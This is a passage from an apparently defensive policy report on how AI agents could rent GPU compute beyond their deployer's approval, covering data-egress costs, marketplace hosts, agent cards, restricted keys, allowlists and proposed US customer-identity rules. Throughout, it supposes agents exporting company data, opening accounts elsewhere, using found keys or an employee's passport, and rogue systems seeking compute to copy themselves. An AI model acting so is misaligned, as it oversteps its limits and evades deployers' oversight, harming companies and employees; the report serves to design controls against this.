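These ties don't stop an agent that can read the sales records from exporting them and training a model on the copy elsewhere. The copy would soon be out of date, which matters for hourly recommendations but hardly matters for a one-time training run.

### Moving one terabyte

Cloud companies use pricing to encourage customers to keep computing close to their data. AWS charges nothing to move data directly between S3 and its virtual machines in the same Region, but it charges for data sent out to the internet. All three hyperscalers charge nothing to bring data in.

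Suppose an agent has to move 1 terabyte (TB), or 1,000 GB, from North America to a GPU cloud on the same continent, and the account hasn't used its free allowance for the month.

| Hyperscaler | Free each month | Price after that | Cost of 1 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 100 GB | $0.09 per GB | $81 |
| Azure | 100 GB | $0.087 per GB | $78 |
| Google Cloud, Premium Tier | 1 GiB | $0.12 per GiB | $112 |
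| Google Cloud, Standard Tier | 200 GiB | $0.085 per GiB | $62 |

The Azure and Google prices come from Microsoft's *Bandwidth pricing* and Google Cloud's *All networking pricing*. Google charges by the gibibyte (GiB), and 1 TB is 931 GiB. Premium Tier is Google's default. The AWS allowance comes from AWS's *Amazon EC2 On-Demand Pricing*. The AWS rate comes from Security Boulevard's *AWS Data Transfer Costs* (2026), which describes its figures as approximate.

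Transferring one terabyte (8 trillion bits) at 1 gigabit per second takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. It could take much longer if the data consists of millions of small files or the new machine has a slow connection, as a gaming PC in someone's home might.

Runpod charges no data-transfer fees, so an agent moving the data there would pay only the hyperscaler's $81 fee. At $3 per GPU-hour, that would rent one GPU for 27 hours. The fee adds a lot to the cost of a small job, but only about 2 percent to the roughly $4,000 cost of renting eight GPUs for a week.

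A much larger dataset is a real obstacle. Moving 100 TB would cost about $7,800 at the AWS rates that Security Boulevard lists, which fall as volume rises, and would take more than nine days at the same speed.

Hyperscalers charge for data transfers out only after the data has moved, so the charge doesn't work as an approval step. AWS waives it for eligible customers who move all their data off AWS or off one of its services, and Microsoft has a similar offer for customers leaving Azure. An agent that copies the data for one job wouldn't qualify.

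The transfer leaves a record in AWS's Cost Explorer tool, which lists data-transfer charges separately. A company might overlook $81 on a large bill, but it could set an alert to catch an account that normally sends out 20 GB a month and suddenly sends 1,000.

### The risks of a marketplace machine

A deployer also has to consider where the data ends up. Anyone can become a host on Vast.ai by installing the company's software and listing a machine. *Our Commitment to Security and Compliance*, an undated page on the company's website, describes two main groups of hosts. Vast.ai tests the machines of one group, "verified hosts," by hand for reliability, but these tests don't establish that the owner is trustworthy.

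Vast.ai checks the second group, its data-center partners, much more closely. They must hold at least ISO 27001 certification, an international standard for managing information security. They also sign data processing agreements, which govern how a supplier may handle personal data. Vast.ai says it gathers documents on each partner's identity, ownership and source of funds. A new customer needs only a working email address and $5.

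Customers can limit their search to these partners with a filter called "Secure Cloud", which Vast.ai recommends for sensitive work. An agent told to find the cheapest GPU might well leave the filter off.

On any Vast.ai machine, containers separate customers from one another, but they aren't designed to protect customers' data from the host, who controls the machine. Vast.ai argues on its security page that hosts have little incentive to look at this data, because they would risk a reputation that took time to build and would have to work out which data was valuable. That argument is reasonable for a typical host and customer, but weaker for a customer whose files are obviously valuable, such as a list of patients or the password to a company database.

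Vast.ai announced in *Vast.ai Achieves SOC 2 Type II Certification* (2025) that it had passed an independent audit of how well its security controls worked over an extended period. The audit is good evidence about Vast.ai's own systems but little evidence about a particular host's. Nanos and colleagues acknowledge that many of the data centers behind the marketplace have their own certifications, but would still like to know more about who runs those data centers.

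Marketplace rentals can also end suddenly. Vast.ai rents some machines by bid, and a customer can lose a GPU when someone else offers more. A job that saves its progress regularly can continue on another machine, but each new machine may belong to a different host, so several strangers could hold copies of the same data.

The legal risk can be greater than the technical one. A company that keeps customer records at AWS normally has a contract governing how AWS handles them. That contract doesn't cover a Vast.ai host, so an agent that moves the records there could put the company in breach of its promises to customers, even if the host never opens a file. In Europe, data protection law requires a contract with any supplier that processes personal data for the company. An agent that finds a cheaper GPU has no obvious reason to check whether the company has a contract with the supplier.

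### Cards and wallets

The simplest way to limit an agent's purchases is to keep reusable payment details out of its reach. The company removes card numbers from files, browser profiles and mailboxes that the agent can read, and doesn't give it the secret key to a wallet. When the agent needs to buy something, it asks a person. These measures don't stop the agent from spending through accounts that already hold credit or a saved card.

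An x402 wallet needs particular care because some sellers accept its payments without requiring the buyer to have an account. Cloudflare's software for agents can prompt a person to confirm each x402 payment, but the deployer has to turn this on.

Asking a person every time defeats the purpose of some agents, so several companies now issue cards for agents. Immad Akhund, chief executive of the financial technology company Mercury, said customers had already been giving agents their virtual cards manually, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards*.

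The most restrictive of these cards work for only one purchase. Ramp's *Agent Cards* describes a card number that Ramp, a corporate card company, creates when an agent is ready to buy. The number works at one merchant, up to the amount requested, and expires after the first authorization or 12 hours, whichever comes first. An agent couldn't use a number created for an office-supplies shop to open an account at Runpod.

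Stripe lets a company apply its own rules to each purchase. According to Stripe's *Issuing for agents*, the check works as follows:

1. The agent enters the card number at a seller's checkout.
2. Stripe sends the company's software the seller's name, the amount and any notes the company attached to the card, such as the approved supplier.
3. The company's software compares them and approves or declines the purchase.
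4. If the software doesn't answer within two seconds, Stripe applies the card's default rules.

If the company's software goes down, nothing checks the seller's name against the approved supplier, and the agent may be able to pay anyone the default rules allow. So the defaults need to be strict too.

Default card rules usually can't single out a seller because they restrict purchases by merchant category, the type of business that the payment industry assigns to each seller. A rule that lets an agent pay Lambda might therefore also let it pay other GPU clouds. Stripe's *Issuing spending controls* describes limits by individual merchant, but only for customers in a private preview. Ramp blocks the category "Computer Network / Information Services" entirely, so an agent can't use a Ramp card to pay any GPU cloud in that category, even if the company approves.

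Limits on how much a card can spend are firmer but not exact. Stripe caps a new card at $500 a day if the company sets no limit of its own. Stripe's spending totals can be up to 30 seconds behind, and sellers can add fees later that push a card over its limit.

A card limit also doesn't cap what the company owes. A reusable credit card with a $50 limit would pass Lambda's $10 test charge and later decline a $4,000 invoice, but the company would probably still owe the money. The limit works much better at Runpod or Vast.ai, where customers pay in advance.

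Card limits are useful only if the agent can't change them. Mercury's *Agent cards* says only a person using Mercury's app can create an agent card, raise its limit or unfreeze it. An agent can still create ordinary Mercury cards through software, but it can't retrieve their numbers. With Stripe, software that holds the company's secret key can change a card's limits, and a company can let an agent create cards. The agent that spends the money shouldn't have that key or permission to create cards.

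According to Ramp's *Payments*, an agent uses the funds and permissions of whoever connected it. Ramp doesn't require the agent to have a separate identity. If a finance director connects an agent, it can draw on the director's budgets, subject to the rules on each one. It is safer for the agent to be connected by a user with access to a single small budget.

### Prepaid credit and restricted keys

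On an account the agent already uses, the deployer can limit spending to the balance by using prepaid credit with auto-pay turned off. If the agent can reach the billing page, the deployer should also remove the saved card so the agent can't use it to buy more credit.

A low balance can hurt legitimate work. When a balance reaches zero, Runpod stops machines that have a network volume, which is storage that can outlast the machine. It terminates machines without one, and the customer can't recover the data on them. A deployer who wants a firm limit should have long jobs save their work to a network volume or outside Runpod.

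An older Runpod guide recommends a command that stops a machine after a set time, such as two hours, for people who sometimes forget to turn machines off overnight. The command won't reliably restrain an agent that controls the machine, because the agent can cancel it.

Restricted API keys limit what an agent can do with the credit. Runpod's *Manage API keys* describes keys that can only read information and keys that reach only chosen serverless endpoints, the addresses where a customer's programs accept work. An agent with an endpoint key can send jobs to a service its deployer has set up. It needs broader permissions to create or delete whole machines, and Runpod calls these "an extremely powerful level of access".

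Runpod keys created before November 11, 2024 have full access to what the company calls its AI API, and it recommends replacing them with restricted ones. Old keys still in settings files are worth checking because they may allow more than anyone remembers.

Vast.ai divides permissions into 11 categories, listed in *Permissions*, and some of the names can mislead a deployer:

- **`instance_write`** lets a key create and destroy machines. Leaving it out looks like a way to stop an agent from renting GPUs.
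- **`misc`** covers searches of the marketplace, so an agent that compares prices needs it. But it also lets a key create serverless endpoints and groups of workers, which can run on GPUs too.
- **`user_read`** sounds harmless, but it lets a key view the account's API keys and environment variables, the settings in which developers often store passwords.
- **`user_write`** lets a key create more keys.
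- **`billing_write`** lets a key transfer the account's credit to another user.

A Vast.ai customer can also restrict a permission to particular resources, such as letting a key read the logs of only one machine. The documented restrictions check values such as a machine's ID, and none of the examples caps the number of machines or their total price. If a key must be able to create machines, the customer therefore still needs to keep the balance small to limit spending.

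A deployer can switch off a Runpod key in the console, which stops further requests made with it. Machines the agent has already started may keep running, so the deployer should also check for those.

### Network destinations

An allowlist lists the network destinations a machine may contact, and a firewall blocks everything else. If Vast.ai isn't on the list, an agent on that machine can't open Vast.ai's sign-up page or send it a request, even if the agent has keys and money. This makes the allowlist the deployer's broadest control. It can also stop the agent from sending out the company's data.

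The main weakness of a network allowlist is that an approved destination can forward requests to unapproved ones. A hosted browser such as Browser Use runs on someone else's machines, so an agent that can reach it may be able to visit any website through it. A general-purpose tool server or an email account can create a similar gap. A company that approves every AWS address also approves the many unrelated businesses that run their services there.

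The allowlist also doesn't automatically apply to machines the agent rents elsewhere. If an agent is allowed to rent a machine at CoreWeave, that machine may have its own open connection to the internet, so the company needs equivalent rules there. CoreWeave offers network policies that can filter traffic by address and by the content of requests, but someone has to write them, and the agent shouldn't have permission to edit them.

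Allowlists take work to maintain. Programmers' tools download software from many places, and a research agent may need to read pages that nobody could list in advance. A company could split the agent into two parts. One would read the open web but have no keys or money, while the other would control machines but reach only approved providers. The company would still have to watch what the first part passes to the second, since text from a web page could contain instructions.

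### Approved accounts and alerts

A company can have its purchasing team open one account at each approved provider. The team owns the account and its payment method, and the agent gets only a restricted key. At CoreWeave, administrators can set separate permissions for creating clusters, managing users and seeing bills. Runpod can break down costs by team or project, so a company can see what each agent spent without opening a separate account for it.

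This gives the company a rule that any account the purchasing team didn't open is unauthorized. Without that rule, someone who finds a $200 charge from Vast.ai may assume another department approved it. An agent can still open another account with a different email address.

Alerts on card payments can reveal accounts at other providers. The company compares each seller with a list of known suppliers and sends any new name to a person for review. Ramp warns that tools bought on employees' cards never appear on a provider's dashboard. A rental at Runpod won't appear on the AWS bill, but it may appear in the company's card records.

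An alert on a card authorization would arrive almost immediately, whereas Stripe says a purchase usually settles one or two days later. In two days, an agent with enough money could spend up to $3,840 at Runpod's default limit of $80 an hour. At Lambda, an authorization alert could reveal the $10 test charge before the agent starts a machine.

Stripe suggests that agents can review transactions and freeze a card when something looks suspicious. The spending agent shouldn't be the only reviewer of its own purchases, and alerts about its purchases should go to a mailbox it can't read. Even well-designed alerts miss payments from a cryptocurrency wallet or an employee's personal card, and they may miss higher spending at a supplier already on the list.

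### The controls in the three situations

The effect of each control depends on whether the agent has an API key to a funded account, money without an account, or neither.

| Control | Agent with a key | Agent with money only | Agent with neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reusable card or wallet in reach | Doesn't affect credit in the account | Takes away the money | Keeps the agent from finding money |
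| Single-purpose cards | Don't affect credit in the account | Limit the amount and often the seller | No effect |
| Prepaid credit without auto-pay | Caps spending at the balance | No effect until the agent has an account | No effect |
| Restricted API keys | Limit what the agent can do there | No effect | No effect |
| Network allowlist | Blocks any provider not on the list | Blocks sign-up and payment | Blocks sign-up |
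| One account per approved provider | Lets the company set the limits | Makes a new account easier to recognize | Makes a new account easier to recognize |
| Alerts on new suppliers | May miss an account already in use | Catch many card payments | No effect without a card payment |

The hardest case is an agent with a key to an account the company doesn't know about. Suppose an engineer leaves the key to a personal Runpod account in a shared project folder. The company can't restrict that key or turn off the account's auto-pay, and the charges go to the engineer's own card. Of the controls in the table, only the network allowlist would stop the agent from using the key, and only if Runpod wasn't on the list. The company should also search its files for stored keys, as many companies already do to protect themselves from hackers.

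An agent with neither a key nor money is the easiest to contain, as long as it doesn't acquire either. It may be able to read a mailbox that receives invoices, or a chat where someone once pasted a card number, so a deployer should check what the agent can already read before relying on any of the other controls.

### When an agent needs several providers

A company may object that a good agent should move work around, because prices differ and popular GPUs sell out. *SkyNomad* (2026) supports this objection. It describes a system that moves AI jobs between regions to use spot machines, which are cheaper but can become unavailable at short notice. In a test based on records of H100 availability at Google Cloud, a job cost $610, within 11 percent of the lowest possible cost. In a test based on AWS records for an older GPU, the cost was within 12 percent of the lowest possible. A simpler method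 based only on availability never chose the cheapest region in either test.

Each set of records came from a single cloud, so the tests don't show how much an agent would save by adding a second provider. An agent may get some of the benefit of moving work without leaving the hyperscaler. But if its GPU quota is zero in every AWS region, switching regions won't help, and a company may have good reason to let it use Lambda or Runpod.

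A company can let its agent move work to another provider by approving providers in advance and setting one budget across all of them. The purchasing team checks each provider's contract and security once, opens an account and adds the provider to the network allowlist. The agent can then choose among the approved providers by price and availability without asking each time. For Vast.ai, approval might cover only the data centers in its Secure Cloud.

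A company needs a single budget across providers because their separate limits add up. At Stripe, a limit on a cardholder applies across all of that person's cards. A company that wants to spend at most $3,000 a month across three providers could issue one card per provider, each with a $2,000 limit, and set the cardholder's limit at $3,000. The agent could then spend up to $2,000 at whichever provider was cheapest, but normally no more than $3,000 in total.

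Because Stripe's totals can lag, several large charges within a few seconds might all go through. In the worst case, charges on the three cards could total $6,000. Smaller card limits or smaller deposits spread over the month would reduce the possible overrun.

A card budget also doesn't cover anything the company pays by invoice, which may include its AWS bill, or any computing that Lambda or CoreWeave has supplied but not yet billed. To cover everything, a company could put a program between the agent and the providers. If the agent asked for eight GPUs for six hours, the program would estimate the cost, subtract it from the shared budget, and start the machines with keys the agent never sees. It would also have to stop them when the six hours were up.

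With this arrangement, the hyperscaler's quota no longer has to limit the agent's total computing. A company that relied on a quota of eight GPUs would need to decide how many GPU-hours it wants the agent to use and set the budget to match. If the agent finds a cheaper provider that isn't on the list, it can ask the purchasing team to approve it. Meanwhile, the job may have to wait or run at a higher price with an approved provider.

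## Do any rules make GPU clouds check their customers, and would that stop an agent?

The controls on a company's own agent only help if the company has set them up. A government could instead require every GPU seller to identify its customers. The United States ordered rules of this kind in 2021 and published a draft in 2024, but it doesn't appear to have put them into force. The draft would also miss many agents because it requires providers to verify only foreign customers' identities. An American company's agent could rent a few machines without showing identification.

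### A proposal modeled on banking

American banks have to check who their customers are, mainly to prevent money laundering and terrorist financing. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the US government require similar checks from companies that rent out computing power. They worried mainly that Chinese organizations could use advanced American chips through the cloud without importing them, and that developers anywhere could train dangerous models without the government noticing.

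| In banking | In Egan and Heim's proposal |
|---|---|
| Banks identify customers and the people who own or control them | Compute providers do the same for their largest customers |
| Banks report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day | Checks begin at a set amount of computing |
| Banks monitor accounts and report suspicious activity | Providers monitor usage and report customers who fit a "high-risk" profile |
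| A unit of the US Treasury enforces the rules | A new unit of the Commerce Department would enforce them |
| An intergovernmental body sets common standards | A similar body would do so for computing |

The full checks would apply only to customers who use enough computing to train a frontier model, a highly capable model that could have dangerous abilities. Egan and Heim measure computing in floating-point operations, the individual calculations a chip performs, and suggest setting the initial threshold at the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, leading models in 2023. GPT-4 cost about $50 million to train, by one estimate they cite, so very few customers would have reached the threshold. The government would review the threshold regularly, partly because better methods can train an equally capable model with less computing.

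A provider could apply this threshold without looking at customers' data. It already records how many hours each customer uses each type of chip for billing, and it can multiply those hours by the chip's speed. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. A customer who reached 100 percent without passing the check would lose access. They don't expect this to happen often, because orders of that size cost tens of millions of dollars and usually go through a sales team.

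Customers above the threshold would have to provide much more than a credit card. The provider would record the company's name, proof of incorporation, registered address, directors and board members. It would also collect the birth dates, nationalities, home addresses and government identification numbers of key staff and beneficial owners. A beneficial owner is anyone who substantially controls the company or owns at least 25 percent of it. The customer would describe in general terms what the computing was for, and the provider would record whether it agreed to supply it.

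Egan and Heim also draw warnings from banking. From 1972 to 1985, American regulators didn't enforce the reporting rules, and few banks complied until one received a $500,000 penalty. Some customers then began splitting large transactions into amounts below $10,000, a practice known as structuring, which Congress later made a crime. An AI developer could similarly divide a project into smaller jobs or spread it over several providers.

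To detect this, providers would have to compare customer lists. Antitrust law may restrict what competitors can share, but Egan and Heim point to private set intersection, a technique that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists. Such a comparison could also show AWS and Runpod that an agent's deployer was a customer of both.

Egan and Heim mention AI agents in a footnote, where they imagine a model that behaves like a computer worm and seeks out more computing power, perhaps to copy itself. They argue that providers should verify that whoever gets access is a legitimate legal entity, which would keep out a rogue AI system. But under the threshold they propose, the full check wouldn't apply until the system was already using an enormous amount of computing power.

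### How far 26 GPUs are from the threshold

A new Runpod account, with its default limit of $80 an hour, can rent about 26 GPUs at $3 each. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second in the number formats commonly used for training, and 30 days contain 2,592,000 seconds. So in a month the account could perform at most:

**26 × 10¹⁵ × 2,592,000 ≈ 7 × 10²² operations**

The best-known threshold in US policy is 10²⁶ operations, from Executive Order 14110, the Biden administration's 2023 order on AI. The account's total is about 1,500 times smaller. At that rate, the account would take 122 years to reach the threshold, and longer in practice because GPUs rarely run at full speed.

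Reaching 10²⁶ operations in one month would take about 38,600 GPUs and cost around $83 million at $3 per GPU-hour. Running the agent's 26 GPUs for the same month would cost about $56,000. Opening similar accounts at two more providers would triple the agent's computing, but the total would still be only about 1/500 of the threshold.

Lowering the threshold enough to catch such an agent would also cover every customer who spends about $56,000 on GPUs, including many university laboratories and small companies. Egan and Heim reject a threshold that covers all AI models because it would burden the industry and produce too much information to be useful. They also leave open how to treat inference, which means running a finished model. An agent might rent GPUs only for inference, to run an existing model or more copies of itself.

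### The 2021 order

The first US measure came two years before Egan and Heim's paper and had little to do with AI. President Trump signed *Executive Order 13984* on January 19, 2021, in response to foreign hackers who rented American servers and could move to new ones before investigators obtained information about the old ones. An agent that leaves AWS for Runpod also benefits from being able to change providers easily, though it may not be trying to hide.

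The order directed the Commerce Department to propose regulations for American providers of infrastructure as a service (IaaS), which is rented computing that customers can run their own software on. GPU clouds fit this description. Providers would have to verify the identity of any foreign person who obtained an account and record their name, address, national identification number and source of payment, which could include a cryptocurrency wallet address. They would also have to record the IP addresses from which the customer used the account.

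The order sets no minimum amount of computing, so it could cover a single rented GPU. But it instructs the Commerce Department and doesn't itself require providers to check customers. It remains part of US policy, and in March 2026 the White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026) extended the national emergency underlying the order for another year.

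### The 2024 draft rule

*Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a draft rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), would require every American IaaS provider to have a written program for identifying its customers. BIS is the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. The department asked for public comments in September 2021 and published the draft in January 2024.

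Providers would collect every customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and internet address. They would then have to verify the identity of foreign customers, including a company's foreign beneficial owners. BIS dropped the requirement for national identification numbers as unduly burdensome and unnecessary for verifying identity. Providers could check documents or use other evidence, as long as they reached "a reasonable belief about the true identity" of each customer.

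A provider would have to specify in its program what it does when it can't verify someone, such as refusing the account or monitoring it more closely. It would also have to keep its records for two years after the customer last used or closed the account. The draft covers free trials as well as paid accounts. Violations could lead to civil or criminal penalties.

A separate part of the draft would require providers to report foreign customers who trained a large AI model that could help carry out cyberattacks. BIS planned to publish the technical conditions separately and update them as technology changed. Those conditions might include the amount of computing used, and a small rental would be unlikely to meet one similar to the 10²⁶ threshold.

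This part implemented Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The identity checks are based on the 2021 order instead. The AGORA database of AI laws and policies describes the rule as proposed in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy collected in March 2025. The rule's later status is unclear.

### Bills on remote access to chips

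US export controls limit who can buy advanced AI chips, but they treat renting the same chips through the cloud differently. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS doesn't consider cloud computing services to be exports. A July 2023 bill discussed by Egan and Heim would have banned support for remote use of controlled chips by anyone in China or Macau.

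The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS require licenses for remote access and penalize violations. Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced the Senate version in December 2025, according to McCormick's office (*Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). The House passed its own version on January 12, 2026, by 369 to 22. On July 30, Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (2026) described the bill as still moving through Congress.

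Supporters see the bill as necessary to make the existing controls work. FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) calls cloud access "a dangerous loophole" through which foreign adversaries can use chips they aren't allowed to buy. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from an AI policy institute, supports the bill but argues that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

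The bill targets foreign users, so it wouldn't stop an American company's agent from renting GPUs. It could affect a foreign deployer's agent even if it rented only one controlled chip, unless BIS exempted small rentals. But BIS would first have to determine that the use of an item could pose a "serious risk" to US national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. A license requirement would give GPU clouds a reason to find out which customers are foreign, though identifying customers isn't the bill's main purpose.

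| Measure | Whom it covers | Would it reach an agent renting 26 GPUs? | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim's full checks | Customers at the scale of frontier training | No | Proposal from 2023 |
| 2021 order | Foreign account holders at American providers | Only through later regulations | Emergency behind it extended in March 2026 |
| 2024 draft, identity checks | All customers for records, foreign ones for verification | Yes, but with verification only for a foreign customer | Proposed, not final as of March 2025 |
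| 2024 draft, training reports | Foreign customers training certain large models | Very unlikely | Order behind it revoked in January 2025 |
| Remote Access Security Act | Foreign users of controlled technology | Possibly, if the deployer is foreign | Passed by the House, in Congress in July 2026 |

### An agent under the draft rule

Suppose an American company's agent reaches its AWS quota and opens an account at an American GPU cloud using the company's name and card. If the 2024 draft were in force, the GPU cloud would record those details but would have to verify them only if the account had a foreign beneficial owner or the customer resold part of the account to a foreign person.

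If the deployer is a German company, the provider would have to verify the company and its owners. The agent might pass if the check consisted of uploading the company's registration papers and the agent had access to them. It would probably have to wait for a person if the provider called the company or asked a director to appear on camera. BIS would let each provider choose its own method, so whether the agent passes could depend on the provider.

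The rule would also depend on providers knowing which customers are foreign. BIS asked the public whether the required details would be enough to identify them. A name, payment card and IP address can all suggest the wrong country, and an agent might enter incorrect details by mistake.

An agent with no person behind it doesn't fit the draft well, because the 2021 order defines a "person" as an individual or an organization. A provider that knew this about a customer would have nobody to identify and would presumably have to refuse. But the provider might see only a plausible name and a working email address, and if the details looked American, it wouldn't have to investigate further.

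The order also defines an account as a "formal business relationship" in which the provider records the details of transactions. A service that rents machines to anyone who pays from a cryptocurrency wallet might argue that it has no such relationship with its customers. BIS would have good reason to reject that argument, since the order mentions wallet addresses as something providers should record. A final rule could settle the matter by covering rentals without accounts.

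### Should small customers have to show who they are?

A rule meant to reach an agent with 26 GPUs has to cover small customers. BIS says commenters on its 2021 notice generally supported verifying all prospective customers. Egan and Heim suggest light checks for everyone and detailed ones above the threshold. Light checks would make it harder for a customer to avoid scrutiny by splitting one large job among many accounts.

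The main practical objection to these checks is their cost. BIS estimates that checking each new account would take a manager about 20 minutes and cost $39. That is small compared with a $56,000 rental but nearly eight times the $5 that Vast.ai requires from a new customer. BIS assumed that each provider would open 100 to 1,000 accounts a year that needed checking, but a popular GPU cloud might open far more.

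BIS estimates that the checks would cost between about $78,000 and $71.5 million a year in total. The range is so wide because BIS didn't know how many companies the rule would cover, and its estimates of that number range from 25 to 1,837. To get the higher figures, BIS assumed that every American telecommunications reseller also sells cloud computing, which it considers unlikely.

A provider could reduce the cost by checking customers only when they first rent a GPU, or by using automated document checks like the one Latitude.sh offers. It would still lose some honest customers who don't want to spend ten minutes finding a passport before trying a $1 machine. A sensible compromise might be to let new customers rent one GPU with only a card and require a verified identity for the second. This wouldn't stop an agent that needs only one GPU, and enforcing a limit of one per customer across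 providers would require them to compare records.

Small companies are likely to find compliance harder than hyperscalers, which have large legal departments to interpret vague rules. *First Proposed Rules Under Biden AI Order Issued*, an analysis by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, warns that the draft's broad definitions would probably draw smaller companies into a complex set of obligations. The i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, objects that the draft sets too few standards for what a "risk-based" program must contain. A small provider may therefore have to buy legal advice or guess what the rule requires.

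BIS would let American resellers adopt the program of the provider whose services they resell, and would let providers that follow approved security practices apply for an exemption. An independent GPU cloud would still have to develop its own program, at an estimated initial cost of $9,440, or apply for the exemption.

### Privacy

Egan and Heim respond to privacy concerns by saying that providers can measure computing use from billing records without reading customers' code or data. This is a good answer to concerns about usage monitoring, but it doesn't address identity records. Under their proposal, most identity records would be about directors and owners of large companies. If the checks covered everyone, a student renting one GPU for an evening might also have to hand over a passport.

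These records could be valuable to thieves. A provider that stores scans of 100,000 passports exposes its customers to a risk they wouldn't face if it stored only their email addresses. The draft would require providers to keep the records secure and limit access to employees who need them. A provider could reduce the risk further by having a specialist company verify customers and storing only the results, if the rule accepted those as sufficient records.

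A provider can also know who a customer is without knowing what the customer's machines are doing. Some clouds offer confidential computing, which makes it technically impossible for the provider to see the customer's data. Egan and Heim acknowledge that providers would struggle to verify a customer's stated purpose. They suggest looking at how the customer's GPUs are connected, because training a large model usually requires a different arrangement from running one. This may not reveal much about a customer with 26 GPUs, since researchers and small companies use groups of that size for many kinds of work.

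### Would customers simply go elsewhere?

Some commenters on the 2021 notice thought malicious users would know how to avoid identity checks. Others warned that foreign customers might leave American providers, which an agent could also do.

Moving from a GPU cloud to an American marketplace wouldn't necessarily avoid the draft rule. It covers any American person or company that offers IaaS, including resellers, so a marketplace that opens accounts and takes payments would probably have to identify its customers. It's less clear whether the rule covers every machine listed there, because it concerns computing products that Americans own or that operate in the United States. A machine that a German host owns and runs in Germany may not meet either condition.

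Foreign providers are a larger gap. BIS proposed to exclude even the foreign subsidiaries of American providers. Customers who object to the checks could therefore rent abroad, and an agent looking only for a low price and a simple sign-up form might do so without intending to avoid the checks.

Egan and Heim reply that the United States should persuade other countries to adopt similar rules. They note that American companies own most of the world's large data centers and that the United States could threaten to withhold chips from countries or companies that refused. When they surveyed other governments in 2023, they expected the European Union to be hesitant after its long negotiations over the AI Act, and Britain to worry about the burden on business. They thought Japan would respond more to arguments about national security than public safety.

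Their reply is much stronger for large training runs than for small rentals. Only a limited number of data centers can supply tens of thousands of connected GPUs, and their owners depend on continued access to new chips. Someone in almost any country can rent out 26 GPUs, and a host with a few machines bought years ago has little to fear from a ban on future chip exports.

Even so, a rule that covered only the main American providers would remove some of the easiest options. An agent may try only the three or four companies that appear most often in documentation and programming guides. If all of them ask for a verified person, it may stop there or ask its deployer for help. Nobody appears to have tested how often this would happen.

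### A named person behind the account

Although models failed AISI's simulated identity check in 2025, an agent with access to its deployer's documents might pass a real one. Even then, the check can be useful because it gives the provider the name of a person or company responsible for the account.

The provider can send that person the bill, ask about unusual activity or refuse them another account after a ban. An investigator who already has a name doesn't have to trace a card through a bank or a cryptocurrency payment through several wallets. The two-year records in the draft would help in cases discovered long after the agent has finished.

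A name wouldn't by itself limit how many GPUs the agent could rent, and the deployer might not know that the account exists. Providers could send a confirmation to the verified person using contact details they had obtained independently, such as the telephone number in a company register. If an agent had opened the account without permission, somebody at the company would then find out before the first invoice arrived.

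An agent that found an employee's passport in a shared folder could also open an account in the employee's name, making the employee appear responsible. The draft would require providers to have a way to help people whose information someone else had used to open an account. Without one, the employee might have to prove that the company's software had rented the GPUs at $80 an hour.
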